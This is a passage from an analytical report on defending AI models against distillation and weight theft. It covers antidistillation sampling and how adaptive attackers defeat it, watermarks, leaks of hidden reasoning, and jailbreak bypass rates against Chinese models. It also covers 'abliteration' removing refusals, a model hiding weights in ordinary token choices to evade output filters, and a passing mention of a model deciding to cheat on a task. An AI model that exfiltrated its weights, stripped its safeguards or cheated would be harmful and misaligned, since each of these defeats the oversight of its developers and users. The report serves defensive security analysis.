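Jiang's student model copied everything it received without checking it, so a more careful distiller should do at least as well. The large fall in maths may also have occurred partly because a student that trains on bare answers learns to skip working it could previously do. A distiller can avoid this. The software agents in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, for example, trained on a teacher's actions alone but still did their own reasoning afterwards. The programming result has a different weakness, which is that the student was already a capable model and may have had little left to learn from the teacher.

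Summaries give away more than bare answers do, because a distiller can rebuild useful reasoning from them. Javaheri and colleagues think a provider would have to leave steps out of the answers themselves to prevent this. But a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, so leaving some out would make the proof useless to the mathematician as well as to the distiller.

### How antidistillation sampling works

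Output perturbation is meant to avoid this problem by changing answers in ways that affect a student model trained on them more than a person reading them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that other researchers have tested most closely. It changes how words are selected as the teacher model generates an answer.

The provider doesn't know which student model a distiller will use, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy student. The provider picks a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on that task. It then calculates the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would increase ℓ fastest.

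When the teacher is about to write a token, the provider estimates what each possible token *v* would do to a student that trained on it. If *s*(*v*) is the proxy's probability for the token, one small training step on *v* changes the proxy's loss in proportion to

*d*(*v*) = ∇ℓ · ∇log *s*(*v*)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each of the proxy's weights. A positive *d*(*v*) means that learning this token would make the student worse at maths.

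Computing *d*(*v*) separately for 100,000 tokens would be far too slow. But *d*(*v*) is also the rate at which *v* becomes more likely as the proxy's weights move in the harmful direction, so the provider can run two copies of the proxy whose weights differ slightly along that direction and compare their probabilities. If the copy further in the harmful direction gives a token a higher probability, training on that token would make a student slightly worse.

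The teacher then chooses its next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log *p*(*v*)/*T* + λ*d*(*v*) )

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's own probability and *T* is the temperature. With λ set to 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger λ gives more weight to harming the student and less to what the teacher would have written.

In the earlier example, the teacher completed "She poured the tea into a ..." with "cup" 73 per cent of the time, "mug" 27 per cent and "shoe" 0.5 per cent. Suppose *d* is −5 for "cup", 5 for "mug" and 20 for "shoe". With λ at 0.1, the probabilities become 48, 48 and 4 per cent. The student learns that "cup" and "mug" are equally likely, and a reader would rarely notice anything wrong. With λ at 0.2, the probabilities become 21, 58 and 21 per cent, so the teacher writes "shoe" about one time in five.

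The provider could also spoil its traces by raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random. Savani and colleagues found that their method harmed students much more than raising the temperature did, for the same loss of teacher accuracy. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one of the inventors gave an example in which the teacher still solved 80 per cent of the problems while the student's accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 per cent. Most of the teacher's text looked reasonable, but codes from a computer protocol appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker conceded that a distiller could probably get round the method.

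### What happens when the distiller adapts

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that a claim about a defence means little until it specifies the attacker. They describe an attacker by its query budget (the total number of calls it can make to the teacher model), its data budget (the number of different prompts it has) and its interface. The interface covers what customers can send, what the provider does to the model's output, and what they receive.

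In earlier tests, the attacker generally asked each question once and trained on whatever answer came back. Libon and colleagues budget prompts and calls separately. Good prompts are hard to write, but repeating one takes only another call, so an attacker short of prompts may still have plenty of calls.

A June 2026 re-test of antidistillation sampling used the original models and data. A 7-billion-parameter teacher answered 5,231 school-level maths questions, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student learned from the answers. The re-test focused on values of λ up to 0.107, at which the teacher still got at least 70 per cent of the problems right. In this range, the original method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent when it reduced the teacher's by 20 per cent.

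Much of that protection disappeared when the attacker did some simple tidying of the text before training, which needs no extra calls and which a provider can't prevent. At the higher values of λ, training on the untidied traces had made the student worse, but training on the tidied ones improved it at every value in the range.

Making more calls helped the attacker further. At the three lowest values of λ, an attacker with at least twice as many calls as prompts recovered almost all of the student's normal accuracy. Libon and colleagues also tried giving customers some influence over how an answer begins. This added about 5 percentage points, and with the larger query budgets the student recovered almost fully across the whole range of λ. Some providers offer this feature, but Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models.

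The defence gives honest customers a reason to repeat questions, so a provider that limited repeats would restrict them as well as distillers. If the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time, a customer who retries until the answer is right needs about 1.4 calls per question on average. Libon and colleagues gave the attacker the same allowance as such a customer, and this was enough for a near-complete recovery at the higher values of λ. A stronger setting leads honest customers to ask more often, which makes them harder to tell from distillers.

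Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence against a distiller that continues with reinforcement learning, using a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with half a billion. At settings where the teacher lost 10 or 30 per cent of its accuracy, the student was clearly worse after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap. The student also ended up better than one trained by reinforcement learning without any of the teacher's text, so even the altered traces were worth collecting. The defence did lasting damage only at a setting where the teacher lost 86 per cent of its accuracy, and a teacher that bad isn't worth copying or paying for. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

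These were small models working on fairly easy maths, and nobody has published a test on a leading model. But Libon and colleagues weren't looking for the strongest attack, so a determined developer could probably recover more than they did.

A distiller can also select which outputs to train on. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) model a contest between a teacher that has to stay useful and a student that gives extra weight to the most valuable examples. They found that existing defences were much less effective against this student than against one that weights every example equally. They also propose a defence that needs less computation and no gradients. It combines the teacher's probabilities with a proxy student's at each token to try to hold back the outputs that would teach the most. But the most instructive step in an explanation is often one that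 an honest reader also needs, so it's doubtful that any version of this approach can strongly limit distillation without making the service worse for honest users.

### Making extra accounts worth less

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves each customer's answers as good as before but is meant to make a large collection of them less informative. A model draws random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and normally these are independent for every request. The method makes them depend on the meaning of the question and on how many times that account has asked something similar.

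It is as if every account rolled a fair die but all of them got the same sequence of rolls. Someone with a single account can't tell the difference, because each answer has its usual probability and a repeated question still gets a fresh answer. But someone who sends the same question from 1,000 accounts gets the same answer 1,000 times.

In the simplest version, which leaves out differences between prompts, a distiller has *K* accounts that make *T* requests each. With ordinary sampling, the gap between the student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). Under the defence, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*T*, so adding accounts does not reduce it. With 100 accounts, the gap would be about ten times as large as with ordinary sampling.

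The method links only requests with similar meanings, so it does less against real distillers, who ask many different questions. It still suits some reported behaviour, such as the many variations on a single data-analyst prompt that Anthropic received. Diao and colleagues also tested the method with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and three smaller open models as students, and the students did worse in maths and programming.

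Diao and colleagues' method also works well alongside account checks. A distiller could avoid the defence by sending all its traffic through a few accounts, but a provider would notice those accounts more easily. The honest customers most likely to be affected are companies that pool answers from many employees' accounts, for example to compare drafts of the same document. They would get less variety than they paid for, which is a much smaller harm than wrong answers.

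### Watermarks that survive copying

A watermark can provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) studies a type in which the provider replaces the random numbers used to choose each token with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Each token keeps its usual probability, so the text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it. According to Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, Anthropic has used this method to watermark text from Claude models released since August 2026.

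A student trained on the marked text picks up a faint tendency to make the same choices. To detect it, Chang and colleagues calculate how the weights of a small, unmarked model would have to change to make the suspect model's answers more likely. They do the same with the teacher's text, once under the real key and many times under decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the changes that any model's answers to such questions would produce, they check which key's changes best match the suspect's. If the suspect has never learned from the marked text, the real key has a one-in-1,000 chance of beating all 999 decoys.

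They tried this on 1,200 student models trained on maths reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the test detected 79 per cent of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier test. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the test detected 45 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning did not remove the signal, so watermarks are more durable than antidistillation sampling in this respect.

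Further training on unmarked text made the signal harder to find in a model's answers, but it remained easy to find in the weights. A copier that publishes its weights, as many Chinese developers do, would therefore be easier to catch than one that sells only access to its model. But the student models had at most 8.2 billion parameters, and a large developer might mix Claude's text with data from many other sources.

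A positive result would be good evidence that a model learned from Claude's text, but it would not prove that the developer used fraudulent accounts. People post a lot of that text online, and the developer could have collected some of it there. The watermark also cannot help with older disputes, such as the one over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, before the first watermarked Claude models came out.

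### The recovery of hidden reasoning

Researchers showed in August 2026 that they could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI added protections that month, but they were incomplete. Also in August, Xint, a company that searches for software vulnerabilities, found another way to recover the reasoning. OpenAI closed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Mascellino doesn't describe any repairs by Anthropic or Google.

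The problem is hard to fix permanently because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The provider therefore has to keep that reasoning and feed it back to the model while hiding it from the customer, and every new feature that handles the conversation is another place where the reasoning can leak. Outsiders were trying to exploit such leaks well before Xint published anything. The campaign that OpenAI reported in September had begun by the first week of July.

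In November OpenAI reported that its own attacks had recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. O'Shei describes two of the changes. Software now scans what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the hidden reasoning that followed it.

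If every attempt had the same chance of success, collecting 1,000 traces would have taken about 1,850 attempts before and would take 500,000 now. OpenAI noticed the July campaign when 16,000 suspicious prompts arrived in two days, so half a million attempts would be hard to miss. This is a large improvement in protection against attackers who rely on known methods.

But the two figures are averages over OpenAI's in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. If OpenAI tried 250 kinds of attack equally often, and one worked half the time while the rest always failed, the average would also be 0.2 per cent. A real attacker would soon use only the one that worked, and would then succeed half the time. The tests also can't include methods that OpenAI hasn't thought of, and outsiders found the two leaks it repaired in August and October.

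OpenAI's test also doesn't measure how much a student model can learn from what customers still receive. A model could score 0 per cent and still produce the kinds of summaries, programs and proofs from which student models learned in other experiments. OpenAI treats protection against extraction as one of several layers, along with detecting coordinated campaigns and acting against the accounts involved. The test also doesn't count the honest customers whose work the new protections disrupt. Developers of software agents often edit earlier messages to correct a mistake or save space, and their agents may now lose the reasoning that came after the edited message.

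### Who can still check the model

O'Shei's complaint that hidden reasoning makes agents harder to supervise also applies to outside researchers. Someone investigating why a model cheated on a task, for instance, has to work from a summary that another model wrote. The summary may leave out the one sentence in which the model decided to cheat. According to Mascellino, raw reasoning is richer training data than final answers because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections, which are also the parts an investigator would most want to read.

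If a provider hides its model's raw reasoning, its own staff can still read all of it and look for signs of trouble, but customers and researchers have to trust the company's account of its own product. Raw reasoning is not always a reliable guide to what a model is doing, as O'Shei admits, so they lose less than they would if it were. But they can no longer notice when the reasoning and the behaviour don't match.

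Some alterations are harder to notice than a missing trace. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which showed that Anthropic's API could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to a session without telling the customer. The additions were presumably meant to contaminate the data of anyone training on the sessions. An outside researcher who studied such a session without knowing about the additions could mistake the defence for the model's normal behaviour.

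How much of this to accept depends on the skill being protected. Hiding the exact reasoning seems to achieve little for school-level maths, but OpenAI's experiment with student models gives a better reason to hide it for coding and defensive security tasks. A provider could hide traces for security work and show them for most other tasks, but it would need to classify requests correctly, and a distiller would have an incentive to disguise security requests as other tasks.

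## What locking down the weights still protects

A rival with a working account can learn something from almost any commercial model, whatever defences the provider adds. A rival that steals the weights gets more, and weight security protects what a rival can't get through an account.

### A stolen copy and a distilled student

A stolen weights file is an exact copy of the model, with all its skills, including ones that nobody thought to ask about and ones the provider blocks. A student model distilled from the original's outputs mostly has the skills its developer asked the original to demonstrate, and it is less reliable on long tasks.

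The stolen copy is also ready much sooner than a distilled one, because a distiller has to collect answers and then train a student model on them. The thief doesn't have to train anything but does need enough chips to run the copy. A one-terabyte file would fill the memory of about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

The thief can also see the model's hidden reasoning and probabilities, which customers don't get. The thief can search for prompts that get around the model's safeguards in private, where the provider can't detect the attempts, and then try them on the public service.

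In other respects, a distilled student is much like a stolen copy. The distiller holds the student's weights, so it can retrain the student as it likes and run it without anyone else's logs or limits. The provider's records cover only the collection of the answers, not what anyone later does with a student or a stolen copy. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept 30 days of traffic for its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, and those records could help it spot a distiller.

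Distilling a model has one advantage over stealing its weights, which is that the distiller can send its questions to the provider's next model, while the thief has to break in again when the stolen copy goes out of date.

### Putting numbers on the difference

If an exact copy of a model is worth *W* to a rival, and the best student model the rival could train on the original's outputs is worth *S*, securing the weights protects the difference, *W* − *S*. Both values are gains over what the rival could build without copying, after subtracting the rival's costs.

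Suppose an exact copy would be worth 5 units a month for 20 months, after which the rival's own models would be just as good. *W* is then 100. If a student is worth a fraction *f* as much per month and arrives *d* months late, its value is

*S* = 5*f*(20 − *d*)

The table applies this to three ways of using the same model. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| Who can use the model | Student's quality (*f*) | Delay (*d*) | *S* | *W* − *S* |
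|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.75 | 4 months | 60 | 40 |
| Vetted customers | 0.30 | 10 months | 15 | 85 |
| Only the company's own staff | 0 | n/a | 0 | 100 |

A defence that slows distillers down makes the weights more worth guarding, even if the public model's student ends up just as good. If the student took 12 months to arrive instead of 4, *S* would fall to 30 and locking down the weights would preserve 70.

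A useful life of twenty months may be too long for some skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. It found that recent open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. A stolen copy loses most of its value for a skill once anyone can download a model that is equally good at it. With a useful life of six months, *W* in the example would be only 30, and a student that arrived after four months would be worth 7.5. Locking down the weights would still protect three-quarters of the copy's value, but the total would be much smaller.

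A company can use the same numbers to decide where to direct its next unit of effort. If a thief succeeds with probability *p*, and the rival will distil if the theft fails, then lowering *p* by Δ*p* saves Δ*p*(*W* − *S*) on average. Lowering *S* by Δ*S* saves (1 − *p*)Δ*S* on average, because a rival that has the weights doesn't need the student. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, and another $10 million would either halve it or reduce *S* by a sixth.

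| Who can use the model | Saving if the money goes on the weights | Saving if it goes on the interface |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Vetted customers | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Only the company's own staff | 5.0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the company should spend the money on the interface for the public model and on the weights for the other two. But if theft were easy, with *p* at 50 per cent, halving *p* would save 10 for the public model, while work on the interface would save only 5. A company whose weights are poorly guarded should therefore secure them first. The calculation also omits the harm interface defences do to honest customers, which is another reason not to overspend on those defences.

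### Models that companies restrict or withhold

Anthropic has come close to running the first two cases side by side. In June 2026 it launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic kept the split for version 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

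The classifiers reduce *S* without reducing *W*. Anthropic found that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus takes over. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the size of the gap. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and Mythos Preview, the slightly weaker predecessor of Mythos 5, scored 57.

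A distiller who asks Fable how to build an exploit mostly gets the weaker model's answer. But someone who steals Fable's weights has Mythos, because the classifiers are separate programs that the thief doesn't have to run. Locking down the weights therefore matters more for cyber skills than it would if Anthropic sold unrestricted access to everyone.

A distiller can still get something useful from Fable despite the split. Fable answers ordinary programming questions with its full ability, and a model that programs well is partway to being good at hacking. A rival could train a student model on Fable's programming answers, then have the student practise attacks by itself.

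OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI similarly limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first, with wider access to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

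In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a distiller's requests were refused at the same rates, collecting 1,000 answers (the size of the *s1* training set) would take about 12,000 attempts with Astra and 2,400 with Sol. Making 12,000 attempts is still feasible, although it is close to the 16,000 suspicious prompts that alerted OpenAI in July. OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers and applies stricter limits to risky accounts, so the distiller's real success rate should be lower.

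To copy the features open only to testers, a distiller would need a dishonest partner or a hijacked account. A provider can watch a few dozen organisations far more closely than millions of customers, so a low value of *S* is reasonable in the vetted case.

The third case also has a real example. Forlini reports that an OpenAI model the company never released or publicly named played a key role in the July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Models carried out the attack during OpenAI's own testing. Outsiders couldn't query the model, so stealing its weights was the only practical way to copy it. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, but theft is still the only practical way to copy it if the company kept the weights.

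Every model a company sells goes through a period like this. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and during that time a rival could get little except by theft. Even then, *S* may not be exactly zero, because companies often use a strong internal model to train the ones they sell, and some of its ability may reach customers indirectly.

### How long a restricted release holds rivals back

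Kevin Xu, the investor who thinks American companies may benefit from letting distillation continue, doubts that restricting models does much. He visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and wrote in the newsletter Interconnected that a gated release of Mythos, Fable or their successors would be "a temporary setback" for some of those laboratories.

Xu argues that distillation makes up for a shortage of data. China has no equivalent of the companies that sell experts' worked examples to American developers. Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore copy answers from American models, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. Cutting off those answers would hurt the independent developers most. But Xu thinks a data industry is easy to build compared with chip-making machines, and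 expects one to appear once there is enough demand.

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba doesn't fit this division well, since Alibaba is a large technology company and the campaign was the biggest Anthropic has reported. Still, Xu's main argument seems right. Restricting a model lowers *S*, but it can't stop rivals from developing the same skill another way. Once they do, the stolen copy is worth less too.

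Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this. Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 and never sold it to the public. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could.

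Z.ai may still have used answers from American models. Anthropic accuses it of distilling cyber capabilities, which could have given it a starting point. But Z.ai couldn't have bought Mythos Preview's answers, so restricting that model delayed Z.ai by about five months at most.

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that the restrictions hold back developers who haven't done this kind of training. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 did not reach ExploitBench's most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

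The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if Moonshot learned to program from Claude's answers but couldn't get the exploits because Anthropic blocked them. Moonshot may also just have put less effort into cyber skills than Z.ai later did.

A delay of a few months can be worth having. Mythos Preview's selected users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during that time. The benefit lasts if the software's owners fix the vulnerabilities before other models can find them.

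### Whether safeguards survive copying

The safety argument for guarding the interface assumes that a student model learns its teacher's skills but not its refusals. Early tests of Chinese open models seemed to fit this assumption. In 2025 CAISI found that software agents running on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack, or trick into working for an attacker, than agents running on American models. DeepSeek's models also complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models, according to the trade publication GovConExec.

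Newer Chinese models refuse more often, though unevenly. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop exploits for ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

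These refusals can be easy to bypass. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a later Moonshot model for the research organisation FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent once the testers used a simple bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but FAR.AI's results are consistent with its findings.

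These models do have safeguards, but weak ones, which doesn't prove that safeguards were lost in copying. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A developer can add refusals after distillation or even copy them, much as DeepSeek allegedly did when it asked Claude for harmless replies to political questions.

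A proper test would compare a distilled model with a version of it trained without the teacher's answers, and none of these evaluations did that. The developers' published results don't help much either. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

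There is much better evidence that safeguards don't survive the release of the weights. CAISI warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals, for example by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. Screening systems that run outside the model aren't included in the download. Weak safeguards do have some benefits for defenders. According to Forlini, Hugging Face told reporters that it turned to a Chinese open model during the July attack because Anthropic's models refused to help.

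A thief can strip the safeguards from stolen weights in the same way. The loss of safeguards is therefore a reason to prevent every kind of copying, especially theft, because the stolen model is more capable than a student trained on its outputs would be.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Attackers could also steal the weights themselves through the interface. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers have had decades to solve the equivalent problem for secret keys, and they know that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

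*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the server that computes a model's answers. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in replies to an accomplice who poses as a customer. For example, when the model is about to complete "She poured the tea into a ...", the server could write "cup" to send a 0 and "mug" to send a 1. Both sentences look normal, so a filter that searches for strange text would miss the message. With 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, the attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in about a day.

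The defence depends on how a model makes its random choices. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should nearly always choose the same words. The provider logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample. If the seed should have produced "cup" and the customer received "mug", something may be wrong.

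Honest servers also produce occasional mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their work. The checker therefore estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and some rounding error, and flags those that are too unlikely. In the experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens had more than one acceptable option. If each of those had two options, an attacker could send about one bit in every 50 tokens without being detected. A free choice among 100,000 tokens could carry almost 17 bits per token.

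By checking the outputs of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an attacker could hide in them to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. A theft that took one day would then take more than 200. Checking an output takes less compute than generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once instead of writing it one token at a time. Checking also catches ordinary server faults, which gives providers another reason to do it.

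Such a delay reduces *W* in the same way a student's delay reduces *S*. In the earlier example, a copy that took 200 days to arrive would be worth about 67 instead of 100. If the model's useful life were six months, the copy would be worthless by the time it was complete.

The method works only if the attacker can't tamper with the logs or the checking server and can't predict which answers the provider will check. It doesn't cover an attacker who steals the hardware or sends signals through the timing of replies. It can't detect distillation either, because a distiller trains on answers that the server produced correctly.

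## Whether nuclear security has a counterpart after all

A country that runs a nuclear power station may get closer to a bomb, though a household that buys the electricity does not. As a reactor runs, some of its uranium turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 of the IAEA's significant quantities. A lawful sale of reactor fuel can therefore leave the customer with weapons material that the supplier never shipped. This is the closest nuclear counterpart to a rival training its own model on answers it has bought.

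### India's CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor. According to *Exporting Disaster*, a history of Canadian reactor sales, the reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million as foreign aid, and it started up in July 1960. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, so it was called CIRUS, for Canada-India-Reactor-United States. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. IAEA safeguards did not yet exist, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out, so the suppliers had little more than that promise to rely on.

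The suppliers saw the danger well before the test. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that data from the reactor alarmed Canadian inspectors in 1968, and that Canadian experts told US diplomats India could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, quotes a 1972 warning from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass the loss off as scrap or processing waste. US intelligence agencies never settled whether India had decided to test. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, this was partly because each agency assumed another was responsible for finding the evidence.

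On 18 May 1974 India exploded a bomb made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have made a bomb from materials imported for peaceful purposes. India insisted that the bomb was a peaceful device and therefore complied with the terms. According to a note by Martin for a Canadian anti-nuclear group, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation and formally ended it in May 1976, after talks on better safeguards failed. But CIRUS stayed in India and went on to produce much of the country's weapons plutonium.

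AI companies now rely on a similar promise in their terms of service, and a customer who breaks it keeps whatever the new model has learned. But the plutonium from CIRUS was a physical material in a known place. At 12 kg a year, India would have gained a significant quantity every eight months, and an inspector with the reactor's operating records could have estimated how much plutonium to look for.

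### Counting spent fuel and taking it back

Safeguards now cover the fuel after it reaches the customer's reactor, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Spent fuel is fairly easy to track because the assemblies are large metal objects that inspectors can count.

Inspections of this kind can miss a programme that a state hides somewhere else. The Arms Control Association (2026) explains that standard inspections cover only sites where nuclear material is present, and that the discovery of secret work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s exposed this gap. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, finalised in 1997, which gives inspectors short-notice access, including to places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. 144 states have ratified such a protocol, but the treaty doesn't require it.

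Fuel take-back goes further by removing the plutonium from the country. The supplier provides fresh fuel on condition that the customer returns the spent fuel, as Russia does for Iran's Bushehr power station. Spent fuel has to cool for some years before anyone can ship it, so the customer always has some on site. Few countries want to accept foreign nuclear waste. A customer that kept the fuel would still need a plant to extract the plutonium. India had one, but US agreements now require American consent before a partner extracts plutonium from American-supplied fuel.

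AI companies have no equivalent of take-back, because a customer can return an answer and keep a copy.

### What bomb tests told rivals

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. This led to the 112th alert from the US detection system, and the first 111 all had natural causes. In his collection of the declassified records, Burr (2009) describes how more flights, and rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, led analysts to conclude that the Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953. The Soviet leadership wanted to keep the test secret and didn't know that the United States could detect it.

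The debris also contained information about the bomb's design. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed the findings, testified in 1954 that the panel had obtained "a considerable amount of evidence as to the type of bomb". Hirsch and Mathews (1990) quote this testimony in *The H-Bomb* to argue that debris from the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, may have helped the Soviet Union build its own. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told them that competent Soviet scientists could have found the key idea in that debris, though he couldn't prove that they had.

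Others who knew the history well disagreed. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that Carson Mark, Bethe's successor at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could have deduced the design from the debris. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, rejected the theory at a seminar described in the Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009). He found it more persuasive that Soviet physicists had the idea themselves. Mark Kramer, another historian at the seminar, thought fallout from an American test in March 1954 might have helped them somewhat.

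A Soviet document supports Holloway on the 1952 test. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) presented an analysis of samples from the 1954 tests as the first systematic study of the American bombs. If that is accurate, Soviet scientists probably learned little from the 1952 debris. The 1954 debris could have helped, but the report wasn't finished until April 1955, and Soviet designers seem to have had their idea within about a year after August 1953.

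The British case is stronger, although it depends on Bethe's memory. He recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had got the idea for their hydrogen bomb from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. The United States had given them the samples.

Analysts can also draw the wrong conclusions from debris. After a Soviet test in August 1953, an American panel worked out from the fallout that the bomb was a different type from the American one, and judged that the design would not scale up well. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) found in Soviet records that the bomb's makers were planning a much more powerful version, and that the design probably helped them towards the real hydrogen bomb (*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). The panel was partly right, since the larger version proved very hard to build, but it underestimated how useful the design was to the Soviet programme.

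Fallout resembles a model's answers more closely than spent fuel does, because fallout reaches any state able to collect samples and nobody can measure how much a rival has learned from it. But it came from rare tests, and governments could contain it by testing underground. The physicist Edward Teller complained that underground testing had removed a source of information about Soviet weapons. The states that learned from fallout also already had their own fissile material.

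### Selling the product without the technology

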